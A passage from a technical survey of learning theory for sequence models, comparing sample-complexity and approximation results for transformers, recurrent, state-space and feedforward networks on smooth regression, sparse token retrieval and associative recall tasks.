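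For a fixed window, a feedforward network that reads all 32 numbers at once should also reach the recurrent network's faster rate, n^(−4/9), if the windows are independent. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (2026) treats targets built by applying several smooth functions in succession. The rate for feedforward networks depends only on the step with the largest ratio of input dimension to smoothness. The target of Kohler and Krzyżak is such a composition, and each of its steps combines d + 1 numbers and passes the remaining tokens along unchanged.

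The same paper also covers inputs that lie in a low-dimensional set. If the 32 numbers in a window always lie in a set of dimension 5, even a generic target with β = 2 has the rate n^(−4/9).

### Transformers reach the same rate

For standard transformers, the first rates were much slower than the minimax rate. *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* gives a rate of n^(−β/(β+D)) for β up to 1, with independent or exponentially mixing data. For β = 1 and D = 32, the exponent is 1/33, while the minimax exponent is 1/17. Halving the bound therefore requires about 8.6 billion times as much data, compared with 131,072 times as much at the minimax rate.

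*Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression with C^{s,λ} Targets* (Lai and Sun, 2026) closed this gap for independent sequences. Its softmax transformers reach the minimax rate n^(−2β/(2β+D)), up to a factor of (log n)², for targets of any smoothness. The construction uses as many attention layers as there are tokens, and the number of attention parameters does not grow with n. The feedforward parts have on the order of n^(D/(2β+D)) weights, as in the balance above. For D = 32, β = 2 and a million sequences, that is about 215,000 weights, ignoring constant factors.

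The proof divides the input cube into cells, and the width of the last feedforward block is of the same order as the number of cells. Attention thus makes the whole window available, and the feedforward part fits the target. The recurrent proof divides the work in much the same way. The constants are again enormous because the number of attention heads, though independent of n, includes a factor of 3^D.

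*Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* shows that for β up to 1, order ε^(−D/β) transformer blocks are enough to reach an approximation error of ε, and at least order ε^(−D/(4β)) are necessary. For β = 1, D = 32 and ε = 0.1, these bounds are 10^32 and 10^8 blocks, ignoring constants.

Recurrent networks and transformers therefore both reach the minimax rate on generic smooth targets, so this class cannot separate them, except through constants and logarithms that the proofs do not determine precisely. The minimax rate limits every method, including any architecture that somebody might invent later. (Transformers can also reach it when the training examples are inside the prompt, according to *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026).)

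### Long inputs in which few tokens matter

In the generic class, every number in the window can matter equally, so each added token makes learning harder. *Approximation and Estimation Ability of Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Functions* (Takakura and Suzuki, 2023) instead lets the target's smoothness differ from one input number to another, which allows infinitely long sequences. In this class, a target that is very smooth in one number depends only weakly on it.

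Let a_1, a_2, … be these smoothness values in increasing order, and define a by

1/a = 1/a_1 + 1/a_2 + ….

The ERM over a suitable class of transformers then has excess risk of order n^(−2a/(2a+1)), up to logarithmic factors. If the target depends on only D numbers, each with smoothness β, then a = β/D and the formula gives the classical rate. If the smoothness values are 2, 4, 8 and so on, their reciprocals sum to 1, so a = 1 and the rate is n^(−2/3), even though infinitely many numbers influence the target. The theorem requires the smoothness to increase with distance from the output position, so the important tokens must be few and mostly nearby.

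In language, the important positions change from one input to the next, since inserting a word shifts everything after it. Takakura and Suzuki model this with an importance function that scores each token in a window depending on the input. The target sorts the tokens by score and applies a function with fixed smoothness values to the sorted list. If the scores depend smoothly on the input and are clearly separated, the rate stays the same up to logarithmic factors.

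In the construction, the first attention layer computes the scores. The following layers pick out tokens in descending order of score, using nearly orthogonal position codes to mark the tokens already taken. As in the norm-based bounds, a longer window does not raise the estimation error. However, the theorem does not prove that transformers have an advantage, and later work has shown that state-space models with feedforward layers can match them on targets of this kind.

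Takakura and Suzuki support the assumption that few tokens are important with an experiment on a pretrained image transformer. The model still recognised a zebra when they masked about 90% of the photo's 196 patches. The evidence is weak because they tested only two photos and chose each masked patch to keep the model's probability for the correct class as high as possible.

### Pairs of tokens and bags of tokens

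An attention head compares tokens in pairs, which suggests a narrower class of targets. Zucker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Rates for Learning Pairwise Interactions in Attention-Style Models*, study outputs of the form

y_i = average over j ≠ i of φ(⟨x_i, A x_j⟩) + noise,

where φ is an unknown function with smoothness β and A is an unknown d × d matrix of rank at most r. Although the interaction takes two whole tokens as input, φ is a function of one number. The minimax rate for learning the interaction is n^(−2β/(2β+1)) apart from logarithms, which is n^(−4/5) for β = 2. Halving the error takes only 2.4 times the data.

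This rate is independent of the token dimension d only if rd is at most (n/log n)^(1/(2β+1)). For β = 2 and a million sequences, the limit is about 9, so at rank 2, d can be at most 4. A matrix of rank 8 on 64-dimensional tokens would need about 10^15 sequences to meet the condition. With fewer sequences, the error in estimating A, which depends on d, can dominate.

Only the exponent of the rate is independent of the number of tokens, T, although Zucker and colleagues describe the whole rate that way. The constant in their upper bound grows in proportion to T, because the data contain only an average over T − 1 interactions, while the constant in the lower bound decreases as T^(−2β/(2β+1)). For β = 2 and T = 100, the two differ by a factor of about 4,000, ignoring other constants. The true dependence on T could be anywhere between the two.

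In simulations, the error fell at nearly the same rate for token dimensions of 1, 5 and 30. The measured exponents were −0.81 and −0.90, where the theory predicts −0.80 and −0.93. Unlike a real attention head, the model has no softmax normalisation. The upper bound also assumes that reordering the tokens does not change their joint distribution.

*Generalization Analysis of Transformers in Distribution Regression* (Liu and Zhou, 2026) treats the tokens of a sequence as independent draws from an unknown distribution. The target is a function of that distribution, such as a smooth function of the average of some feature. Additional tokens then provide more information about the same distribution instead of adding dimensions.

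Liu and Zhou replace Hölder smoothness with a Barron condition, which limits how strongly high frequencies contribute to the target. Their transformer has a fixed attention layer and a trainable feedforward layer. Its excess risk is of order n^(−1/2) up to a power of log n, so the token dimension affects only the logarithmic factor and the constant.

However, the theorem requires extremely long sequences. It sets the length T to order (√n)^(8R ln √n) for some constant R, which grows faster than any power of n. With all constants equal to 1, even 100 training sequences would need about 3 × 10^18 tokens each. The proof allows weights so large that they magnify any sampling error in the attention output, so it needs a huge number of tokens to keep that error small enough.

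### The target decides the rate

The table lists the rates without logarithmic factors, with β = 2, d = 4 and a window of 8 tokens where these apply.

| Target | Rate | Data needed to halve the error | Model in the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any smooth function of the window | n^(−1/9) | 512 times | recurrent network (Jiao and colleagues), transformer (Lai and Sun) |
| Recursion through one number | n^(−4/9) | 4.8 times | recurrent network wired to match (Kohler and Krzyżak) |
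| Function of the token distribution | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | transformer with fixed attention (Liu and Zhou) |
| Smoothness values 2, 4, 8, … | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times | transformer (Takakura and Suzuki) |
| Variance from one past return and one past variance | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times | iterated feedforward network (Deng and colleagues) |
| Interactions between pairs of tokens | n^(−4/5) | 2.4 times | attention without softmax (Zucker and colleagues) |

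The differences between the rows come from the targets, and the table does not show that either attention or recurrence learns faster. In the first row, the transformer and the recurrent network both need 512 times the data. A transformer should also reach the second row's rate of n^(−4/9), by the result on compositions, because it can copy a fixed window into one position and compute the recursion step by step in its feedforward part.

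The recursive wiring reduces the number of weights because the network learns H once instead of once per step. For a fixed window, this affects only the constant. As the window grows, the constant may matter more than the exponent, but none of these theorems compares the constants of two architectures on the same target.

Proving that one architecture needs more data than another requires a lower bound on the number of samples the first needs to learn a target that the second can learn with fewer.

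## Sparse retrieval: a task on which transformers provably need fewer samples

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove lower bounds of this kind for a retrieval task in which every output depends on a few tokens whose positions are given in the input. Earlier comparisons, such as *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, mostly concern how large a model must be to represent a task, not how many training sequences it needs to learn it.

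### The task

In q-sparse token regression, each position i holds a token x_i and a list of q positions. The output at i is g(the q tokens on that list), without noise, where g is the same unknown function at every position. The tokens and the lists change from one sequence to the next, so a learner cannot simply memorise which positions matter. Here is an input with T = 4, q = 2 and one number per token, where g adds the two tokens:

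| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 3 | −1 | 5 | 2 |
| Positions to read | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Output | 7 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

In the simple form of the task, every position has the same list. If that list were (1, 3) in the example, all four outputs would be 8.

The loss is the squared error. Unless stated otherwise, the training loss in the theorems below uses one randomly chosen output per sequence. The task is meant to isolate one ability, and *Statistical Separations* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu, 2025) calls it a toy task. The table shows how the number of training sequences depends on T in the theorems.

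| Architecture | Simple form | General form |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one layer, q heads | almost independent of T | almost independent of T |
| Recurrent network | almost independent of T | at least some power of T |
| Feedforward network | at least order Td | at least order Td |

The lower bounds hold only for certain learning rules, and the power of T for recurrent networks turns out to be very small.

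### How attention finds the tokens

The construction uses fixed position codes with order log T entries, like those in the lookup example of the previous sections. Here each code is a unit vector, and two different codes have an inner product of at most 1/2. For example, the extended Golay code, an error-correcting code, supplies 4,096 suitable vectors with 24 entries each. The input at position i consists of the token x_i, the code of i and the codes of the q positions on its list.

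Head h retrieves the h-th token on the list. Its matrix W_QK is zero except for one block, which compares the h-th requested code at position i with each position j's own code. As in the lookup example, scores of order log T are enough to put almost all the attention on the requested position.

Each of the q heads returns a different one of the q requested tokens. The feedforward part of the layer then has to compute g from these tokens, which is an ordinary regression problem with qd input numbers. This problem does not depend on the sequence length.

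Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also trained a transformer on the task with q = 1 and T = 100. The product of the trained W_Q and W_K matched the block pattern of the construction, although they trained the two matrices separately. So ordinary training can find this solution at that length. The guarantee applies to the ERM, and they leave the training algorithm's behaviour to future work.

The input format suits attention very well, because each request is a vector that a head can match with a single inner product. Ordinary text doesn't list the relevant positions, so a model has to infer them from the content. The comparison is still fair in one respect, because the lower bounds for the other two architectures hold for any encoding of the same lists.

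### Why one layer needs about q heads

A single head can return only one weighted average of the tokens. That is enough if g is itself an average, but not for most other functions. For the lower bound, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues use

y = (1/√(qd)) · Σ (‖x‖² − E‖x‖²),

where the sum runs over the q requested tokens. The tokens in the first half of the sequence have independent standard normal entries, those in the second half are zero, and every position in the second half requests tokens 1 to q.

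At such a position, each head returns d numbers, and each of these is a weighted sum over the requested tokens. The attention weights may also depend on the tokens and can reveal up to q more linear combinations per head. H heads therefore reveal at most H(q + d) combinations of the qd unknown numbers. The output is a sum of squares in which every direction counts equally, so whatever lies in the remaining directions stays unpredictable. The average squared error is at least

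1 − H(q + d)/(qd),

even with unlimited data. For q = 10 and d = 100, the error is at least 0.89 with one head and 0.45 with five.

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues summarise their result by stating that a one-layer transformer can learn the task if and only if it has at least q heads. The bound above is slightly weaker, since for q = d = 10 it reaches zero at five heads and so does not rule out a solution with six. They prove the exact threshold of q heads only for transformers whose attention scores never compare token contents with position codes. Their construction meets this restriction.

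The need for many heads also comes from having only one layer. A deeper transformer could retrieve one token per layer and store it, much as Takakura and Suzuki's construction selects tokens one after another.

### How many sequences the transformer needs

Suppose a ReLU network with one hidden layer of m units can approximate g with a squared error of ε_g. Take the ERM over one-layer transformers with q heads, m hidden units and a suitable limit on the norm of all weights. With high probability, its risk is at most of order

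ε_g + √((m q(d + q) + q³ + q d²)/n),

apart from logarithms of n and T. This form assumes that the transformer's output is clipped at a large constant. Without clipping, a further factor multiplies the square root and grows with q, d and the weight norms. Since the outputs contain no noise, the best possible risk is zero, and the bound is an excess risk over the best of all predictors.

The expression under the root is roughly the number of weights. Each of the m hidden units takes as input q retrieved vectors with about d + q numbers each, which gives m q(d + q). Each of the q heads has a matrix with about (d + q)² entries, which gives the other two terms. If m is much larger than d + q, most of the samples are needed to learn g, and if it is much smaller, most are needed to learn to retrieve.

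The logarithms hidden in this count can be larger than the count itself. Let q = 1 and d = 10, and let the output be a linear function ⟨u, x⟩ of the requested token, with an unknown vector u of length 1. Two hidden units are enough, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. The formula then gives 22 + 101 = 123. But for T = 1,000, each input vector also contains two position codes. With the Golay codes it has 10 + 24 + 24 = 58 entries, so W_QK alone has 3,364. Including the feedforward part, the transformer has about 3,500 weights. For a risk of 0.1, the theorem requires on the order of 350,000 sequences, not counting other constant factors.

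A better rate should be possible, because the clipped loss is bounded and never negative, and the construction brings it close to zero, so the variance condition for fast rates holds. With the same number of weights, the risk is then of order 3,500/n, so reaching a risk of 0.1 takes about 35,000 sequences.

Both figures are far above what the task requires. A learner that knew the task's structure could look up the requested token and find u from ten sequences by solving ten linear equations. In general, any learner needs at least order qd sequences. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues suggest that analyzing the actual training process might bring the transformer's bound closer to that minimum.

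### Why a feedforward network needs order Td sequences

The feedforward lower bound applies to networks whose first layer multiplies the whole input, flattened into a vector of Td numbers, by a trained matrix W. The later layers are unrestricted, so they may be infinitely wide, contain attention and use the list of requested positions in any form. The task is the simple form with q = 1, in which the requested position is uniformly random, the tokens have independent standard normal entries and the output is ⟨u, x⟩ for the requested token x.

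The theorem covers two kinds of learner. One trains with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of W, until the gradient is zero. The other picks the smallest W among all networks whose training loss is below some threshold. In both cases, every row of W is a linear combination of the n training inputs. The training loss depends on a row only through its inner products with those inputs, so a component orthogonal to them would make W larger without reducing the loss.

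On a new sequence, the network therefore sees only the part of the input that lies in an n-dimensional subspace of a Td-dimensional space. The output depends on a direction that is random with respect to this subspace. On average, a fraction n/(Td) of the output's variance is visible, and no later layer can recover the rest. For the least favourable u, the risk is at least

1 − n/(Td).

For T = 1,000, d = 10 and n = 1,000, the bound is 0.9, while a network that always outputs zero has a risk of 1. Reaching a risk of 0.1 requires at least 9,000 sequences. The bound holds for any training loss.

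The feedforward network fails because it doesn't share weights across positions. A transformer applies the same matrices to every token, so what it learns about u from a token at position 3 also applies at position 700. The feedforward network has separate weights for each position, so it has to learn u again at each one. If W were the identity matrix, the later layers could solve the task perfectly, but weight decay rules this out until the training inputs span the whole space.

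Weight decay is common in practice, so the condition is mild. But the theorem does not cover networks trained from random initial weights without any penalty, because their W keeps a random component outside the span of the data.

At T = 1,000 the theorems do not separate the two architectures, because the feedforward requirement of 9,000 sequences is below even the improved transformer bound of 35,000. The feedforward requirement passes 35,000 at about T = 3,900 and reaches 900,000 at T = 100,000, while the transformer bound grows only through its logarithmic terms. Including the constants missing from the transformer bound would move the crossing point to longer sequences.

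### Recurrent networks succeed when all outputs ask for the same tokens

An output may depend on later tokens, so Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues use bidirectional recurrent networks. One hidden state runs forward through the sequence, another runs backward, and an output network combines the two at each position.

In the simple form, the codes of the q requested positions are available to the network from the first step. Its state has q slots of d numbers each. At every step, the network compares the current position's code with the requested codes and, if one matches, adds the current token to the corresponding slot. At any position, the forward state contains the requested tokens from earlier positions, and the backward state contains those from later ones. The output network can compute g from these two states and the current token.

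Small errors could spoil this scheme on long sequences. If the network added 0.001 instead of zero at each step, a slot could be off by 1 after a thousand steps. The construction avoids this with a pair of ReLU units,

ReLU(z − b) − ReLU(−z − b),

which turns every value between −b and b into an exact zero and moves other values by only b. Errors then enter a slot only at the step that fills it, however long the sequence is.

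The guarantee for the ERM has the form

risk ≤ order of ε_g + √(polynomial/n),

where the polynomial is in q, d, m, the norm limits, 1/ε_g and log(nT). Its degree remains unspecified, so the theorem establishes that T hardly matters but gives no usable number of sequences.

It also needs a stability condition like the one in the bounds of Chen and colleagues. The update has the form h + f(h, x), and the class contains only networks in which f changes by at most 1/T times the change in h. Each step then enlarges a disturbance by a factor of at most 1 + 1/T, so the logarithm of the cover's size depends on T only through log T. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues say that without such a condition, current techniques give a requirement that grows linearly with T. The network they construct for the task satisfies the condition because its f does not depend on h.

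Recurrent networks share their weights across positions, as transformers do, which is why they avoid the feedforward network's problem.

### Separate lists force the network to remember everything

In the general form, every position has its own list, and the hidden states at position j depend only on the other positions. The network reads list j after those states are fixed, so they must contain the answer to every possible request.

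Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues turn this into a lower bound for the task with q = 1, normal tokens and a linear output. Their recurrent networks may use any update function, including those of LSTMs, as long as the state's norm never exceeds a fixed limit, set to 1 here. A matrix U reads the state, and the output network amplifies differences in what U returns by at most a factor s. If the average squared error is below a certain constant, the width w of the state satisfies

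w ≥ cT/ln(1 + s²‖U‖²),

and the weights satisfy

s²‖U‖² ≥ cT/ln(1 + w),

where c is another constant and ‖U‖ the spectral norm.

The proof counts how many different values the state must be able to take. For one sequence, the answers to all possible requests at position j form a vector of T − 1 independent standard normal numbers. Two such vectors from different sequences are typically about √(2T) apart, and one can draw exponentially many sequences in T while keeping every pair of vectors far apart. An accurate network has to reproduce most of these vectors from its states. Because the output network can amplify differences by a factor of at most s, the states must lie a certain distance apart after multiplication by U.

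But the number of points that far apart in a ball of radius ‖U‖ is at most exponential in the dimension, which gives the bound on w. The logarithm of this number is also at most of order s²‖U‖² ln w, by Maurey's sampling argument, which Trauger and Tewari use to cover attention matrices. This gives the bound on the weights.

If s stays fixed, ‖U‖ must grow roughly like √T, so it is about ten times as large for T = 100,000 as for T = 1,000. In a norm-based guarantee whose required sample size n grows with the square of this norm, n is then about a hundred times as large. That alone does not show that the network needs more sequences, because such guarantees are only upper bounds.

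### Why the smallest network memorises

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues get a lower bound on n by fixing the learning rule. Among all recurrent networks whose training loss is at most some ε, the learner picks the one with the smallest total weight norm. This rule idealises training with a small weight penalty. The proof shows that for small n the rule selects a network that has learned nothing.

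That network sets all its recurrent weights to zero and uses only the token at the output position, which is almost never relevant to the answer. It projects the n training tokens at that position onto a line. With reasonable probability, there is a line on which the closest two are at least order 1/n² apart. A ReLU network with n units can then fit a piecewise linear function through the n training labels, with a squared weight norm of order n³. The resulting network has zero training loss but fails on new sequences.

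A network that has learned the task must satisfy the bound on s‖U‖. If the output network has k layers, s‖U‖ is spread over k matrices, so the norm of each matrix only has to be the k-th root of s‖U‖. The total squared norm is then at least of order (T/ln w)^(1/k).

As long as n³ is well below T^(1/k), memorising the training set takes a smaller norm than solving the task, so the minimum-norm learner memorises. A network whose state has fewer than n entries may be too narrow to memorise, but when n is small compared with T, it is also too narrow to solve the task. The theorem is that when n is below some fixed power of T, the risk stays above a constant with at least a fixed probability over the training set (about one in six in the proof). This holds even if the state's width and the weights are very large, provided they are not fully exponential in T.

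The transformer guarantee also holds for minimum-norm learning. The constructed transformer has a norm that grows only with log T. A minimum-norm transformer that reaches the same training loss has a norm no larger than the construction's, so the guarantee for the norm-limited class covers it. The difference between the architectures therefore does not come from comparing two learning rules.

### The size of the recurrent lower bound

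The theorem does not specify the power of T, but the proof limits it. With the smallest allowed depth, k = 2, the condition n³ < T^(1/2) means n < T^(1/6), ignoring constants and logarithms. That is about 3 sequences for T = 1,000 and 10 for T = 1,000,000. With d = 10, every learner needs about ten sequences anyway. The recurrent lower bound does not exceed the transformer's upper bound of 35,000 sequences until T is around 10^27.

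The theorem separates the architectures only for extremely long sequences. Recurrent networks may need many more samples than the theorem establishes, since its proof uses a rather inefficient way of memorising, and a more efficient one would raise the exponent.

The proof also depends on having one label per sequence. If the training loss covers all T outputs, as is usual for language models, the memorising network has to fit nT labels. Its squared norm is then of order (nT)³, which is far above T^(1/2) even for a single sequence, so the argument gives no lower bound.

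The proof also assumes a fixed limit on the state's norm. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues justify this by noting that one can rescale the state and adjust the other weights without changing the network's predictions. But rescaling changes the weight norms, and these determine which network the learner picks. A state that stores T numbers of ordinary size has a norm of about √T. If the limit grew at that rate, U would no longer have to grow, and the proof would need another reason why solving the task requires large weights. The limit is meant to resemble layer normalisation, but standard layer normalisation gives a vector with w entries a norm of about √w, which grows with the state's width.

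The lower bound also does not apply to every way of training a recurrent network. If we fix the recurrent weights by hand so that the state stores every token, and train only the vector u, then ten sequences of any length are enough for d = 10. For a fully trained network, counting weights gives an upper bound on the number of samples that grows at least as fast as T², up to logarithmic factors, because U connects a state of width of order T to a layer of the same width. The theory does not determine where the number of samples a recurrent network needs for this task falls between T^(1/6) and T².

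The bound on the state's width holds for any learning rule and training loss. Unless its weights are enormous, a recurrent network whose state is much narrower than T has a risk above a fixed constant on this task, however many sequences it trains on. On long inputs, a fixed-size network's excess risk over the best predictor is therefore approximation error.

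## How much state a recurrent model needs to match attention

After reading its input, a recurrent model can answer questions about it only from its state. A state of s numbers with b bits each has at most 2^(sb) possible values. Suppose the input is a table of R keys, each paired with one of K values, and a query at the end names one key. There are K^R such tables, and a model that answers every query correctly needs a different state for each, so

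sb ≥ R log₂ K.

For R = 1,000 and K = 1,024, a table contains 10,000 bits, so storing it takes at least 625 numbers of 16 bits each. Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can guess from partial information, implies that 90% accuracy on random tables still requires at least 534 numbers. With 100 numbers, accuracy cannot exceed about 24%, however many sequences the model trains on. Attention has to store the table too, but it keeps a vector for every token, so its memory grows with the input without any change to its weights.

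Additional recurrent layers help only by adding state. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) proves that a stack of recurrent layers is equivalent to one layer with the same total number of state bits. For tasks in which q answers, each with K′ possible values, determine m stored tokens, each with K possible values, the paper also gives a lower bound on this total of order m log K − q log K′. As printed, the bound is never positive, because answers that determine the tokens must satisfy K′^q ≥ K^m. Fano's inequality multiplies the second term by roughly the error rate, so the bound can be positive.

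Trained models need far more state than this minimum. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026), models stored up to 32 values, each with 26 possibilities, or about 150 bits in total. Their state had 1,024 numbers, or 16,384 bits at 16 bits each, yet recall still differed between recurrent designs. With a much larger state, every design solved the task. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), a gated linear-attention model needed more state to reach 90% accuracy as the number of stored pairs grew, while softmax attention was at least 99.9% accurate throughout.

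Interference between stored key-value pairs is one reason for the gap. Many recurrent designs sum all their pairs into one d × d matrix and read it with a matrix product. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) proves that, for unstructured keys and targets, no such matrix can rank every correct target first once the number of pairs grows in proportion to d², the number of entries in the matrix.

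### Tokens whose importance is known on arrival

A small state can be enough if the model can tell which tokens matter as they arrive. Suppose every token x_j has a score μ_j between −1 and 0, and the output depends only on the token with the highest score. Two running sums are enough:

Σ e^(χμ_j) x_j and Σ e^(χμ_j).

A recurrent model can compute a softmax average by keeping two running sums, one of the weighted token values and one of the weights. A feedforward layer computes each token's terms, a linear state update adds them to the sums, and another feedforward layer divides the first sum by the second. The state has d + 1 numbers at any sequence length. If the best score leads by 0.1 and T = 1,000, χ = 120 gives all the other tokens together less than 1% of the weight.

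Nishikawa and Suzuki (2024), in *State Space Models Are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection*, extend this idea to several tokens. Their target is Takakura and Suzuki's, a smooth function of the tokens in a window after sorting by importance. They assume the following:

- The j-th smallest smoothness value of the function is at least j^α, so only order (log 1/ε)^(1/α) tokens matter at accuracy ε.
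- The scoring function is also smooth, and increasingly so in tokens further back.
- The scores at ranks i and i + 1 differ by at least a constant times i^(−ν), for some fixed ν.

As in the transformer construction, the first block scores the tokens and each later block picks one. Each later block uses the ratio above to pick its token, then records the token's position so that the blocks after it can exclude that token. This exclusion is difficult because a state-space layer with a fixed filter can weight a token only by its distance from the output. Nishikawa and Suzuki therefore write the mask that excludes the chosen tokens as a sum of N products, in which one factor depends on the distance and the other on the recorded position. The layer computes N sums over the window, and the next feedforward part combines them.

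The stated excess risk for the ERM on n independent sequences is of order n^(−2a/(2a+1)), where a summarises the smoothness values as before. This is the same rate as for transformers. The bound also contains a power of log n and a factor (log T)^13, which is about 8 × 10^10 for a window of T = 1,000.

Their covering number depends on the window length T only through ln T. The layer sums T tokens without normalizing, so an error of η in every filter entry can change the output by about Tη. The grid on the weights must therefore be T times finer, which adds ln T per weight for each such layer. Attention avoids this term because its weights over the tokens sum to one.

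### The mask needs more channels than the proof allows

The logarithm applies to a network with a fixed number of channels, but the mask needs more channels as the window grows. For one taken token, the mask is a T × T table with a row for every distance and a column for every recorded position. It has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A sum of N products is a matrix of rank at most N, and the squared trace of a matrix is at most its rank times the sum of its squared entries. If T = 1,000 and every entry is within 0.001 of the correct value, the trace is at least 999 and the sum of squares is at most about 1,003, so the rank, and therefore N, is at least 995.

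Nishikawa and Suzuki state that N of order log²(1/ε) is enough. That is about 48 here, up to a constant factor, and no constant factor can make up the difference as T grows. The error is in a lemma that replaces e^(−x) with a Taylor polynomial. The polynomial is accurate for x up to about ln(3/ε), but the proof also uses it for values of x of order T² and above, where the polynomial is enormous.

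The paper's theorem on associative recall relies on the same lemma. According to the theorem, a network whose size is a power of log K can recall any pair from a list of up to about K/2 pairs. This contradicts the counting argument, because the list contains at least K/2 bits and the state can't hold that many. The state has only a power of log K numbers, and the weights are too small for more than a power of log K bits of each number to affect the answer.

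A weaker equivalence should still hold. With order T channels, a state-space model can store the whole window, and its feedforward layers can do the selection. If the window and the reach of the scoring function stay fixed as n grows, the rate in n is the same as for transformers, but the constant grows like a power of T. The state is also of order T, which a sliding window requires anyway because the model has to remove each token when it leaves the window. Nishikawa and Suzuki do this by subtracting a second state-space model that reads a delayed copy of the input, and storing the delayed tokens takes a buffer as long as the window.

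When the window is the entire sequence, a nonlinear recurrent network could do better by keeping a running list of the r highest-scoring tokens, which takes about r(d + 1) numbers.

### Lookup inside a regression task

*A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) studies a task that combines recall with estimation. Each sequence has its own hidden vector θ, and each response is ⟨x, θ⟩ plus noise, where x is an earlier token vector. The model predicts each response from everything before it. In the lookup version, each token also carries one of R keys, and each key appears once per cycle, in random order. The response uses the x from the previous token with the same key. If key b arrived with x = (2, 0), the response at the next b is 2θ₁ plus noise, so the model needs an estimate of θ and the vector that came with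 b.

Their measure is regret, the excess risk over the best of all predictors, summed over the T positions. Regret of order T means a constant excess at every position, and regret of order √T means the average excess vanishes as T grows. The table gives results for R much smaller than √T, with the best possible weights in each class. None of the models has feedforward layers.

| Class | Size | Regret |
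|---|---|---|
| Attention without softmax | fixed depth, any width and window | order T |
| State-space, gates affine in the input | fixed depth, any state size | order T |
| State-space, sigmoid gates in the first layer only | fixed depth, total state below order R/log R | order T |
| The same | two layers, d heads with 2R state numbers each | at most order √T |
| Softmax attention | two layers, two heads, width of order log R, window of order √T | at most order √T |

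The lower-bound proofs count how many of the R keys a model can serve. If the model's outputs for all possible next keys are combinations of the same m random quantities, it can serve at most m keys. Without softmax, an L-layer attention model's output is a polynomial of degree at most 3^L in the code of the next key. The codes have order log R entries, so the number of terms is a fixed power of log R, which falls far below R as R grows. With two layers the degree can be 9, so this argument gives a lower bound only for extremely large R. In the third row, each number in the state adds at most order log R to the count.

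Unlike the counting argument, these lower bounds hold even for numbers with unlimited digits. The doubling network from the discussion of VC dimension could store a whole table of values in one such number, but only because a nonlinear update can unpack the digits, and the classes in the table have no mechanism for doing that.

Arda and colleagues call the difference between log R and R an exponential width advantage for attention, but it isn't a memory advantage. With d = 1, R = 32, T = 10,000, and signal and noise variances both equal to 1, the attention construction keeps a window of about 300 tokens, while the recurrent state has 128 numbers in total. Attention needs the long window to estimate θ, not to find the key.

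State-space models do better in the two simpler versions of the task. When each response depends on the current x, one-layer linear attention has at least 15% more regret than a one-layer state-space model, to leading order. When the response depends on the x from k steps earlier, a state-space model with a convolution over k + 1 tokens has regret of order √T, and attention of fixed depth needs a window of at least order √T to match that regret.

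Experiments with ordinary LLaMA-type transformers and Mamba-2 on a 30-armed bandit with delayed rewards agree with the main results. Scores ran from 0 for ignoring the history to 1 for the best predictor. As R rose from 8 to 128, the smallest total width needed to score 0.8 stayed between 10 and 24 for transformers but grew rapidly for Mamba-2. With a fixed delay of 16 steps instead of keys, the smallest transformer to reach 0.8 used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest Mamba-2 that did. Each result is the best of several training runs, so it shows what a model can achieve rather than how it typically performs after training.

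### Why these results are compatible

The targets differ in when the model can know which tokens matter. Nishikawa and Suzuki let a token's importance depend only on that token and earlier ones. Their example is a passage about a man called Bob followed by a question about his job, but it fits their definition only if the question comes first. In the lookup task, the key comes after the R vectors and may refer to any of them. Sparse token regression with one shared list differs from the form with separate lists in the same way.

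Depth matters less. The number of blocks in Nishikawa and Suzuki's network grows like a power of log n, whereas Arda and colleagues fix the depth. More layers may remove the lower bounds for attention without softmax and for affine gates, but they cannot remove the limit set by the number of bits in the state.

The results also differ in what the learner chooses from data. Nishikawa and Suzuki's theorem is statistical, because the ERM chooses the filters and the feedforward weights from n sequences. The comparison by Arda and colleagues is about representation and doesn't involve n. Its lower bounds still have a statistical consequence, since a class with regret of order T keeps a constant average excess risk however much data it trains on. Its upper bounds don't show how many sequences it takes to find the right weights. Counting parameters would give a data requirement that grows at least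 in proportion to R for the state-space construction and like a power of log R for attention, but both are only upper bounds on the data needed. The lower bound of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues is on the number of training sequences, for a learner that picks the smallest weights.

*Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026) analyzes the statistical error of recall, but only for attention. It proves that the empirical risk minimizer over softmax transformers has an error of about exp(−c(ln n)^(α/(α+1))), where α depends on the task, and that no method can improve on this except in the constant c. Proving a slower rate for recurrent models on the same task would establish a statistical separation between them and attention.

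### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

For the lookup task, attention over the last 2R tokens could fetch the vector for each key, and a state-space layer could then average the evidence about θ. In the example above, this would shrink the attention window from about 300 tokens to 64.

Cooper and colleagues prove an advantage of this kind for selective copying, in which the most recent number in the text specifies how far back the model must look for the token to output. A state-space model has to store every token that the number might point to. Sliding-window attention has to reach back to the number itself, so the windows of all its layers must add up to at least that distance. The hybrid carries the number forward in its recurrent state and uses attention to look up the token in a shorter window. Its size grows with the logarithm of the task's size, and its memory grows more slowly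 than the input. In experiments on selective copying and on recall with several keys, hybrids matched or outperformed pure models with up to six times as many parameters.

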